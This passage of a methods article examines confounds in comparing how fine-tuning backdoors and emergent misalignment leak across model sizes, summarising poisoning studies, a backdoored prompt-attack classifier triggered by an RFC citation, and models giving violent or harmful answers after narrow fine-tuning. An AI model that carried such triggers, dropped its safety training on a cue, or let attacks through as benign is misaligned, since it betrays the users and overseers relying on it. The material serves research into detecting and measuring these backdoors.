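# Confounds in comparing fine-tuning leakage across model sizes

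## What leakage is and what a comparison across sizes asks

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a new skill or manner. The examples can tie a behavior to a condition. A company may want a model to write legal prose only under a certain system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and an attacker may want a model to drop its safety training only after a secret phrase. The trigger is the word, phrase, format or system prompt that accompanies the behavior in the training data. Training rarely confines the behavior to the trigger perfectly, and leakage is when the behavior appears on prompts that lack the trigger. If a large model leaks more or less than a small one, the comparison seldom shows that size is the cause, because the two models usually differ in many other ways.

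Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model like the attacker's. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained it on ordinary harmless requests and two equal-sized sets of harmful questions. In one set, a three-word Latin-sounding phrase followed each question and the answer complied; in the other, the phrase was missing and the answer was a refusal. One resulting model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 had the phrase, complied with 96% of harmful test questions that included the phrase and none that lacked it. When the researchers substituted a similar-looking phrase, it complied with 7%.

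### Trigger strength, leakage and near-trigger response

The 96% is an estimate of trigger strength, which security papers call attack success rate:

Trigger strength = P(behavior | trigger, triggered fine-tune)

Leakage concerns prompts without the trigger, and it is a difference between two models:

Leakage = P(behavior | no trigger, triggered fine-tune) − P(behavior | no trigger, control fine-tune)

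The control fine-tune is the same model, trained with the same settings on matched data that leave out the triggered behavior. The original model is a poor substitute, because fine-tuning changes a model whatever the examples contain. Souly and colleagues gave their models 100 harmless questions worded to look harmful. The original Llama refused 6% of them, a version fine-tuned without any poisoned examples refused 29%, and the poisoned version refused 39%. Poisoning therefore appears to add 33 points of needless refusal when measured against the original model, but 10 when measured against the unpoisoned fine-tune.

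The same subtraction matters for leakage itself. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, to label incoming prompts as attacks or as benign. Some training examples were poisoned: they paired an attack containing the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a citation of an internet standard) with the label "benign". After training on 50 poisoned examples, the classifier labeled every attack with the phrase as benign. It also missed 10% of the 60 test attacks without the phrase, but a classifier trained with no poisoned examples missed 8.3%. Leakage was therefore 1.7 points, or one test prompt out of 60, which is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

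A near-trigger prompt lacks the trigger but resembles it in wording, form or meaning, and the near-trigger response is the rate of the behavior on such prompts:

Near-trigger response = P(behavior | near-trigger prompt, triggered fine-tune)

Measured leakage depends heavily on how closely the trigger-free test prompts resemble the trigger. In Lelle's classifier, citations of other RFC documents set off the behavior 96% of the time, citations of other standards bodies in the same form 17%, and random rare phrases 3%. The control classifier's rate was zero for all three, so the same model's measured leakage ranged from 3 to 96 percentage points.

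A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when told "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", but never when the prompt mentioned a road trip instead. This is a conditional form of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment is a spread from a narrow behavior to other harmful behaviors, whereas leakage is a spread from prompts with the trigger to prompts without it.

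Both can happen at once. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a system prompt that included an arbitrary code string as the trigger. On general questions outside finance, the model gave misaligned answers 60.7% of the time with the trigger and 49.3% of the time under other system prompts. The paper reports the "narrowness" of such results, which is the rate with the trigger minus the average rate without it, here 11.4 points. Narrowness falls when leakage increases, but it also falls when the trigger's effect weakens, so it can't be used to measure leakage.

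Souly and colleagues started from the same Llama model and found no compliance without the trigger. The two experiments measured different behaviors, so their figures can't be directly compared. An obvious possible explanation for the contrast is that Souly's data set matched every harmful answer given with the trigger phrase to a refusal without it, while the other data set had no examples of good behavior without the code string. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) also included such counterexamples in a triggered data set, which combined 6,000 samples of insecure code behind a trigger with 6,000 of secure code without one. Including or omitting these counterexamples may move leakage across much of its range even when parameter count is fixed.

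### Learning rate, LoRA, rank and seed

In fine-tuning, an algorithm compares the model's output with the answer in a training example and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that answer more likely. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment and strongly affects how readily a model learns a trigger. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after the trigger, they needed 90 poisoned examples to reach a trigger strength above 80% at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only 20 at a rate sixteen times as high.

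Adjusting every parameter of a large model is expensive, and many experiments use a cheaper method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It freezes the model and trains a small addition, the adapter. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, write the result for one weight matrix as

W = W* + αBA

where W* is the frozen original with n rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed multiplier. Only A and B change during training. The inner dimension r is the rank. With n = 4,096 and r = 16 the adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers for this matrix, where full fine-tuning would have 16.8 million, and the change BA can act along at most 16 independent directions. Rank thus limits how complex a change the adapter can make.

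A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. In Lelle's experiments it determined which examples received the trigger, the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in seed show only how noisy the training is. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) counts how often models trained with a trigger produced their trained output on 1,000 prompts without it. With an ordinary LoRA adapter in a single layer, five seeds of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave counts of 5, 3, 4, 5 and 3, while all five seeds of Google's Gemma-2-2B gave zero. Seed noise is unlikely to explain that gap, but differences other than size could also explain it, since the models come from different developers and the adapters had ranks of 42 and 64.

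### What would happen if only parameter count changed

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that, with a one-word trigger, ordinary queries set off the hidden behavior 1.2% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.0% in a 12-billion Mistral model and 0.8% in OpenAI's 20-billion gpt-oss. The rate falls as the models grow. Saying that size causes the fall is a claim about how much the 7-billion model would have leaked with more parameters and everything else unchanged, which nobody observed.

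Write L(N, C) for the leakage of a model with N parameters under conditions C, where C covers everything else: pretraining data, architecture, training recipe, tests. What an experimenter sees is the gap between a large model under its conditions and a small model under its own. That gap splits into two parts:

L(N₂, C₂) − L(N₁, C₁) = [L(N₂, C₂) − L(N₁, C₂)] + [L(N₁, C₂) − L(N₁, C₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of size, and the second is the effect of the other conditions. The data show only their sum. In the example above, the gap between the smallest and largest models is 0.4 points, whereas a second trigger word lowered the rate by 0.6 to 0.9 points in each of the three models. So a modest difference in conditions could easily produce the entire trend or hide a larger one.

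The obvious remedy, making C₁ and C₂ equal, cannot be fully achieved because parameter count cannot be changed alone. A model gains parameters by becoming wider, deeper or both, and a larger model can even have fewer layers. Zhao and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, while their Qwen3-4B, with half the parameters, has 36. Width also changes which learning rates work. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the learning rate that keeps LoRA training stable and effective falls in proportion to 1/√n or 1/n as the width n grows, depending on how the adapter is initialized. Using the same rate for both models therefore gives the wider one larger steps relative to what suits it, but retuning the rate changes the training recipe. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, so two models trained on the same number of examples may not learn the same amount.

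Epidemiologists have argued over a very similar problem with body weight. As *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* recounts, a trial cannot assign people to lose weight, only to diets or exercise that may lead to weight loss and that also affect health in other ways. Some epidemiologists conclude that a causal question is well defined only if it specifies an intervention. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, think this is too strict, because heat waves cause deaths even though nobody can prevent a heat wave. They are right that a question can be meaningful when the intervention is infeasible, so asking about the effect of size is legitimate. But the other side is right that, in practice, the answer may depend on how the change comes about. The obesity literature also suggests a partial solution. If several interventions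 reduce weight in different ways and all improve health to a similar degree, weight itself is more likely to be the cause. Likewise, if leakage changed in the same way whether models grew in width or in depth, and did so in several model families, it would be fair to call size the cause.

### Companions of size, consequences of size and faults of measurement

Some differences between a small and a large model only happen to accompany size, such as model family, pretraining data, the developer's post-training recipe and settings that an experimenter changed for convenience. These should stay fixed, since no reasonable version of the question includes them. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high trigger strength. They could not tell why, and listed differences in fine-tuning method, learning rate and model size as possible reasons.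 *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows why it helps to hold model family fixed, though it reports a margin of correct answers on factual questions and not leakage. The margin was 4.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 in Qwen3-4B, but 24.9 in Llama 3.2 3B, whose size falls between them. Comparing Llama with only the smaller Qwen model could have made the difference look like an effect of size.

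Other differences are consequences of size. A larger model may be better at recognizing the trigger and distinguishing it from similar phrases, and it may learn the behavior from fewer examples. Lelle found, for example, that after five poisoned examples, trigger strength was 58% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and zero in the 1.5-billion version. Whether to remove such a difference depends on the question. If the aim is to measure the total effect of size, equalizing learning speed would remove part of that effect.

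*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a variable on the causal path can make the estimated total effect too large or reverse its sign, as well as make it too small. In the paper's simulated population, higher education raised women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points. After adjustment for smoking, the apparent effect was 13 points, because education also reduced smoking and the adjustment removed that protective route. Model size could also affect leakage in opposing ways, with faster learning increasing it and sharper recognition of the trigger reducing it. An experiment that equalized only one of these could then produce an estimate well above the total effect, or one in the opposite direction.

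Other confounds are measurement faults, which change the measured leakage without changing the model's behavior. Lelle's scoring counted an answer with neither of the two permitted labels as a missed attack. That is sensible for a security filter, but a small model that garbles its output more often would appear to leak more, unless its control fine-tune garbled just as much. A judge model that misreads clumsy answers can cause a similar error. Floor effects can also hide real differences in leakage, because models that all score zero look the same. In the TopKLoRA experiments, 59 of 75 models never produced the trained output on their 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Baseline rates can differ between models too. Souly and colleagues kept only test questions that their Llama model refused before any fine-tuning, and another model might already answer some of those. Subtracting the control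 removes part of this distortion, and rescaled measures of leakage are meant to remove more.

Even with the companions of size fixed and the measurement sound, a comparison can give very different answers depending on how it treats the consequences of size. Lelle's 1.5-billion-parameter model responded to unfamiliar RFC citations 16% of the time after 15 poisoned examples and 92% after 25. By 25 examples its trigger strength had reached saturation, the level near 100% where more training hardly raises it. The 7-billion model was saturated after 15. Suppose, for illustration, that it also responded to unfamiliar RFC citations 92% of the time at that point. At an equal dose of 15 examples, the larger model would leak 76 points more on these near-trigger prompts. At equal trigger strength, with 15 examples for the larger model and 25 for the smaller, the difference would be zero. The equal-dose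 comparison suits a developer who worries that a fixed number of bad examples will slip into the training data, while the equal-strength comparison suits someone who wants to know whether large models are worse at telling a fully learned trigger from similar prompts.

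## Choosing models that differ in size and little else

An experimenter can repeat a fine-tune with another learning rate or more examples, but hardly anyone can repeat the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model. Anything the developer did differently for the large and small models therefore remains a confound that later controls can't fully remove.

### Developer, tokenizer and pretraining data

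Models from different developers differ in almost everything. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained small models to give a fixed refusal to any instruction that ended in the meaningless string "tq". With 150 triggered examples, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B reached a trigger strength of 87% to 93%, while Qwen2.5 0.5B stayed near 10%. The Qwen model is the smallest of the three, but its pretraining also differs, so size may not explain the gap. Sumit and colleagues therefore compare only the direction of effects across model families, and their magnitude only within a family.

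Developers also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into the units (tokens) a model processes. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and Gemma 3's has 262,000, so the same trigger may be one token in one model and three in another. In the "tq" experiments, the refusal sentence took 12 tokens in Qwen and Llama and 14 in Gemma. Staying within a family mostly solves this problem, but small differences can remain. Gemma 3 4B has a slightly larger output vocabulary than Gemma 3 1B, probably because the 4B model also accepts images, whereas the 1B model handles only text, as *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) notes.

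Pretraining data is harder to equalize, because "the same amount" can mean the same number of tokens or the same number of tokens per parameter. The table gives both for four popular open model families. The figures come from *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Those for Qwen2.5 are based on the assumption that every model in the family trained on the full data set.

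| Family | Smallest model | Tokens (per parameter) | Largest dense model | Tokens (per parameter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 18 trillion (36,000) | 72B | 18 trillion (250) |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 36 trillion (60,000) | 32B | 36 trillion (1,100) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | about 15 trillion (1,900) | 405B | 15.6 trillion (39) |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 2 trillion (2,000) | 27B | 14 trillion (520) |

A difference in leakage between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models could come from a sevenfold difference in training data. The Qwen3 models don't have that difference, but the smallest was trained on more than fifty times as many tokens per parameter as the 32B model.

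Some changes in architecture are unavoidable. From Llama 3's 8B model to its 405B model, the number of layers rises from 32 to 126 and the width quadruples. Meta also lowered the peak learning rate in pretraining from 0.0003 to 0.00008, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025). Other changes are the developer's choice. Qwen3 models up to 4B use one matrix both to read tokens in and to score possible output tokens, while the larger ones use two separate matrices. The two smallest Qwen3 models, 0.6B and 1.7B, are unusually well matched because they have the same number of layers and attention heads, have the same context length, and both use a single matrix for input and output. Nearly all of the difference in their parameter counts comes from width, but the larger model is less than three times the size of the smaller one.

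### Small models distilled from large ones

Many small models learn partly from a larger model, a process known as distillation. In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the token that actually came next. In distillation, the target is the whole set of probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible next tokens. *Gemma 2* (2024) writes the quantity that the smaller "student" minimizes as

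−Σ P_T(x | c) log P_S(x | c)

where c is the preceding text, the sum runs over possible next tokens x, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The student is thus rewarded for matching the teacher's second and third choices as well as its first.

Google used this method for all of the Gemma 3 models, but in the Llama 3 series only some sizes were trained with it. *AdditiveLLM* (2025) describes Llama 3.2 1B as pretrained with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) puts the data for this kind of pretraining at up to 9 trillion tokens. A size comparison of the 1B, 8B and 70B Llama models therefore includes one distilled model and two trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text without distillation.

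Qwen3 has a similar break between sizes in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The 32B and 235B models went through several rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning. In the smaller models, and in a 30B mixture-of-experts model, distillation from those two replaced most of that training. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B therefore mixes a difference in post-training method with the difference in size, which comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-14B avoids. Meta also used its 405B model to improve the 8B and 70B models in post-training, so those two are better compared with each other than with the 405B model.

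Nobody has shown how earlier distillation affects leakage, but there is evidence that distillation can change how specific a trigger becomes. Sumit and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, in three ways on the same prompts, then compared its refusal rate on the trigger "tq" with its average rate on six other two-letter strings. The rate on "tq" was 1 percentage point higher when the model learned from human-written answers, 40 points higher when it learned from a teacher's answers, and 51 points higher when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher already had the triggered behavior, whereas developers distill models before any trigger exists, so the effect on an ordinary fine-tune could be much smaller.

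The same experiments show how a difference in training can look like an effect of size. When the trigger was at a random place in the instruction, the large teachers in all three model families gave the trained refusal to 0.2% to 2.2% of instructions with no trigger, and their small students gave it to 5.8% to 12.0%. But the teachers were trained with LoRA on 200 triggered examples, while the students had all their parameters trained on 150 triggered examples and the teachers' answers. With the trigger at the end of the instruction, the Llama teacher and student both had a rate of 0.1%.

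### Total and active parameters

The models discussed so far have mostly been dense, which means they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks (experts), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses eight at a time, so only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

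Either the total or the active parameter count could serve as the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Total parameters limit how much the model can store, while active parameters determine how much computation it does per token. *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that the mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters. By that rule of thumb, Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, would resemble a dense model of about 110 billion, a size between its two counts. Researchers who put dense and mixture-of-experts models on one axis have to choose a count, and the choice can change the order of the models.

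### The correlation between size and emergent misalignment

The main evidence that larger models generalize more broadly from bad training data comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They measured emergent misalignment in models trained without a trigger, so their results are not about leakage. But their choice of models raises the same problems.

One study fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. Each open model received a LoRA adapter of rank 32, trained for 43 update steps on 5,400 examples of insecure code. A second copy of each was trained on secure code as a control. The models then completed 240 sentences, three times each, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure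 code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

The effect in the table is the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code. The two figures in each row are for two seeds, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Effect |
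|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | 3.06\*, 4.42\* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 37B | 1.34, 2.29\* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 1.02\*, 1.21\* |
| GPT-4o | 200B (estimate) | unknown | 2.38\* (one figure) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 5B | 0.11, 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 70B | 0.99, 2.06\* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 70B | 0.33, −0.37\* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 3B | 0.34, 1.00\* |
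| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 3B | 0.29, 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 4B | −1.46, −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 8B | 0.07 (one seed) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 8B | 0.22, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | 4B | −0.28, 0.28 |

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of r = 0.67 between total parameters and the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters.

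They call size the primary predictor of emergent misalignment, based on several results. When they fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment rose to r = 0.90. All 12 became significantly misaligned this time, so the correlation did not depend on small models showing no misalignment. Larger models also lost more accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (r = 0.72). Earlier work had found small mixture-of-experts models less vulnerable than dense ones, but the large mixture-of-experts models here were vulnerable. They take this as a sign that size matters more than architecture.

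The medical result is good evidence that the ranking of these models doesn't depend on insecure code. It also counts against a general threshold at 200 billion parameters, since even the 4B model became misaligned. But it can't show that size produces the ranking, because both experiments used the same models. If DeepSeek's pretraining or post-training makes its models unusually susceptible, that would raise the correlation in both experiments.

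The top of the size range is the weakest part of the design. The three open models above 200 billion parameters come from two developers, and all three are mixture-of-experts models. The sample includes no smaller DeepSeek model, so the data can't separate the effect of DeepSeek's size from that of its training recipe. It also includes no dense model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't show that size matters more than architecture. GPT-4o's size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate from 2024. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also hides most of the training settings, so there is no way to confirm that GPT-4o was fine-tuned the same way as the other models.

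The two 70B Llamas are the largest open models by active parameters, and neither had a consistent effect. When the seeds in the table are averaged, the correlation across the 12 open models is about 0.8 with total parameters and about 0.4 with active ones. (The same calculation for all 13 models with total parameters gives 0.79, somewhat above the published 0.67.) Schreiber and Goldstein chose total parameters because all of them may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. That is reasonable, but the strength of their result depends on this choice.

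Models of equal size also differ a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average effect of 3.7, compared with 1.8 for the base version without post-training. That gap is larger than the effect in Qwen3-235B. At 70 billion parameters, the base model had the larger effect. Llama-3.1-70B had an average effect of 1.5, while the post-trained Llama 3.3 had none.

The evidence within families is mixed. The effect in Qwen's instruction-tuned models rises from zero at 4B to 0.3 at 30B and 1.1 at 235B, which is the table's best evidence that size matters. In Llama's instruction-tuned models, the effect is 0.2 at 8B and zero at 70B. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation between size and the effect is only about 0.3. Schreiber and Goldstein say that the models above 200 billion drive the result, and they acknowledge in an appendix that it may reflect differences between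 families.

An earlier study, Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), found the opposite trend in models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein report its correlation as −0.63, with larger models less misaligned, though the result was not significant (p = 0.07). They argue that this is compatible with their own result, because misalignment was uniformly low in that range and may begin to rise only above 200 billion parameters. That may be right, but then the evidence for an effect of size comes entirely from the few models whose size is hardest to separate from their other differences.

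Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation between model size and misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets with a single LoRA configuration, and measured the rise in eight kinds of misaligned behavior on a scale where 1 is the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average (0.57), well above Llama-3.3-70B (0.31). Part of Ministral's score may reflect damage to its general abilities, which fell by almost 7 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B and 12B tied at 0.22, although the larger model had three times as much pretraining data.

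Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored 0.24 and 0.20. The same two models differed sharply in the opposite direction in work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite as support for an effect of size. After training on bad medical advice, the 32B model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the 8B model at most 9%. So even the difference between two models in the same family can depend on the training data and the test. These two models are also on opposite sides of the break in Qwen3's post-training.

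The lowest score in the set, 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, may be an artifact of the model's architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism by which most language models combine information across a text. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the LoRA adapter did not modify. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapter had less influence on this model than on the others as a result. The same LoRA settings can have unequal effects on models with different architectures.

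### Models trained for the purpose

The cleanest way to vary size is to control pretraining. The research group EleutherAI did this with Pythia, a series of open models that all trained on the same text in the same order. Researchers who use Pythia therefore don't have to guess whether a larger model had better data. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the checkpoints and code are public.

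*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) studies whether a student model acquires a teacher's preference for a word when the training objective leaves that word out. Madl calls this "leakage", though it involves no trigger. Within the Pythia family, the student's probability of producing the word rose with size across seven models up to 6.9B (rank correlation 0.86). The differences across families were far larger, with a probability of about 0.0006 in Gemma 3 270M and 0.79 in Qwen3.5 0.8B. Madl does not attribute the cross-family differences to size, because the models also differ in general capability.

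Pythia's drawback is that its models are small by current standards and have had no post-training as assistants, so they can't be used to study some behaviors. For example, a model that has never learned to refuse harmful requests can't learn to stop refusing them after a trigger.

A drawback of holding the number of tokens fixed is that smaller models get much more training relative to their size. Pythia's 70-million-parameter model had about 4,300 tokens per parameter, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model had about 43. Souly and colleagues instead used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently, to train dense models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch.

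Their poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random gibberish. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 of these documents in the training data and failed with 100. The measure was how much less predictable a model's text was after the trigger than without it. This is a form of trigger strength and can't measure leakage, because a model that produced gibberish with or without the trigger would show no difference.

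At 20 tokens per parameter, clean data grows with the model, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Equal trigger strength across sizes could therefore mean that dilution by the additional clean text offsets the faster learning of larger models.

To separate the effects of model size and amount of data, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual data. At the same model size, the attack was about equally strong with four times as much clean text, whereas it should have been weaker if clean text dilutes the poison. These runs also allow a nearly direct test of size, because the 600-million model with double data trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion model with half data trained on 20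 billion. The experiment included 72 models, with three seeds for each of 24 combinations of size, data and number of poisoned documents.

The check covers only a fourfold range of data at the two smallest sizes, while clean data grows more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. In a separate experiment that extends the check somewhat, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia-6.9B to switch to German after a trigger. They started from checkpoints that had already trained on different amounts of clean text, again over a fourfold range. The model learned to respond to the trigger after about the same number of poisoned batches each time.

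Leakage may be more sensitive to clean data than trigger strength is. In the same Pythia experiment, poisoning made the model switch language somewhat more often after similar-looking triggers. Further training on clean text quickly reduced this response, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A large model that saw more clean data after its last poisoned document could therefore leak less because of that data, not its parameter count. A study of leakage would need its own runs with half and double the data, as well as an unpoisoned model at every size.

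### What each design can support

From strongest to weakest, the available designs are:

1. Models trained from scratch at several sizes, with the amount of data varied separately and several seeds. This design can support a causal claim about size, within the range tested and for that training recipe. Only a few laboratories can afford it above about 10 billion parameters.
2. An existing controlled series such as Pythia. A trend here supports a claim about size at a fixed amount of pretraining data. Whether it holds for modern assistants is a separate question.
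3. Neighboring sizes from one dense family with the same training route, such as Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B or Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. One pair supports a claim only about those two models, whereas the same trend in several families would point to size. This is the best design within reach of most researchers.
4. Sizes from one family that cross a change of recipe, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, or Gemma 3 1B and 27B. The result can tell a user which release leaks more, but not why.
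5. Models pooled from several developers, with one or two sizes from each. A correlation in such a sample can suggest a hypothesis or help predict how a similar model will behave. Adding more test prompts makes each model's score more precise but does nothing to separate size from developer.

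## Giving every model the same trigger and the same tests without it

Using the same trigger and the same trigger-free test prompts for every model is the right place to start, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The same string can act as a different trigger in each model, and tests that detect most of the leakage in one model can miss most of it in another.

### One string, several triggers

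Model families differ in their chat templates as well as their tokenizers. A chat template is the fixed set of markers that separate the system prompt, the user's message and the reply. The Llama-3.1-8B template that Zhao and colleagues used always includes a system block containing a date, followed by any custom system prompt. Qwen3-4B gets a system block only if someone supplies a system prompt. If every harmful training example has a trigger in the system prompt, a Qwen3 model could learn to respond to any system prompt. It would then seem to leak nothing when tested without a system prompt and a great deal when tested with a harmless one. Llama can't learn that cue because its system block is always present.

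Models also differ in which part of a trigger they respond to. The clearest evidence comes from Lelle's prompt classifier, whose trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Every version was trained on the same 546 ordinary examples, plus any poisoned ones. Lelle then put about 40 phrases, one at a time, in front of the test attacks and counted how often the classifier labeled the attacks benign.

Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B with the same data, trigger and settings. One of the three Llama runs barely learned the trigger, with a trigger strength of about 30%. The table compares the other two with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all after 25 poisoned examples. Classifiers trained without poison let through at most 1% of attacks in any of these categories, so the table's figures approximate the amount of leakage.

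| Phrase in front of the attack | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 100% | 97%, 90% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 26%, 21% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 48%, 43% |
| Other technical standards, no section number | 16% | 59%, 54% |
| Laws and regulations | 3% | 48%, 45% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22%, 19% |

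Qwen responded to the rare token "RFC", and Llama to the trigger's first word, "per". The two Llama classifiers let through 96% and 89% of attacks that followed a phrase starting with lowercase "per", but only 10% and 6% of those that followed any other phrase. They responded 90% and 85% of the time to "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control. In Llama's tokenizer, the first token of "perfunctory" is the same "per" that begins the trigger. That one phrase accounts for most of Llama's average on random rare phrases. Writing the whole trigger in capitals cut Llama's response rate to between 5% and 8%.

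Qwen leaks almost 70 points more than Llama when tested with other RFC citations, but Llama leaks over 40 points more than Qwen when tested with citations of laws. Because Llama is slightly smaller, a researcher who ran only one of these tests could mistake the result for an effect of size.

Lelle can't explain why the models responded to different parts of the trigger. The cause may be the tokenizers, how common each token was in pretraining, or a tendency for one model to rely on early tokens and the other on informative ones. The two successful Llama runs agree closely, but two runs are too few to establish a family trait. The problem may be smaller within a family. After 25 poisoned examples, the 1.5B and 7B Qwen 2.5 models had nearly the same average response to a shared set of 20 phrases (26.5% and 26.1%).

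The same model can look very leaky or hardly leaky at all depending on the trigger's wording. Lelle also trained the 1.5B Qwen model with a longer trigger, a claim of administrator approval made mostly of common English words. Its trigger strength averaged 79% over three seeds. Slightly altered versions of the phrase worked 58% to 70% of the time, but no other category got above 3%. Lelle suggests that the model learned a combination of several words because it had no single rare token to rely on.

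### How test prompts decide the leakage found

Dubiński and colleagues show how much misalignment a test can miss when its prompts are far from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with no planted trigger, and measured emergent misalignment on eight general questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When they added a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, the rates at 90% insecure code rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. The gap between the two models was at most about 2 points on the plain questions and about 18 points on the same questions in a coding format.

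A second experiment used insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. On plain questions, both models again gave almost no misaligned answers. When the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 7.1% and GPT-4o's only to 0.3%. A GPT-4.1 control trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone was not the cause. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, so these results can't show how size affects leakage. But a small and a large model could also give similar results on one test and different results on another.

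A comparison that relied on one or two questions could also get the direction of a trend wrong. Averaged over the eight questions, misalignment in the coding format rose steadily with the share of insecure code. But on the question of what the model would wish for, GPT-4o's misalignment fell again at high shares, and the difference was too large to be seed noise.

The most useful part of this work for comparing model sizes is its matched pairs of prompts, such as the fishing trip and the road trip in the poisoned-recipe experiment. The two prompts are otherwise the same, so the difference in misalignment must come from the fishing cue. Comparing a question about fishing with an unrelated one about philosophy would also pick up differences in how likely each question is to get a bad answer.

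#### When training and test prompts always differ

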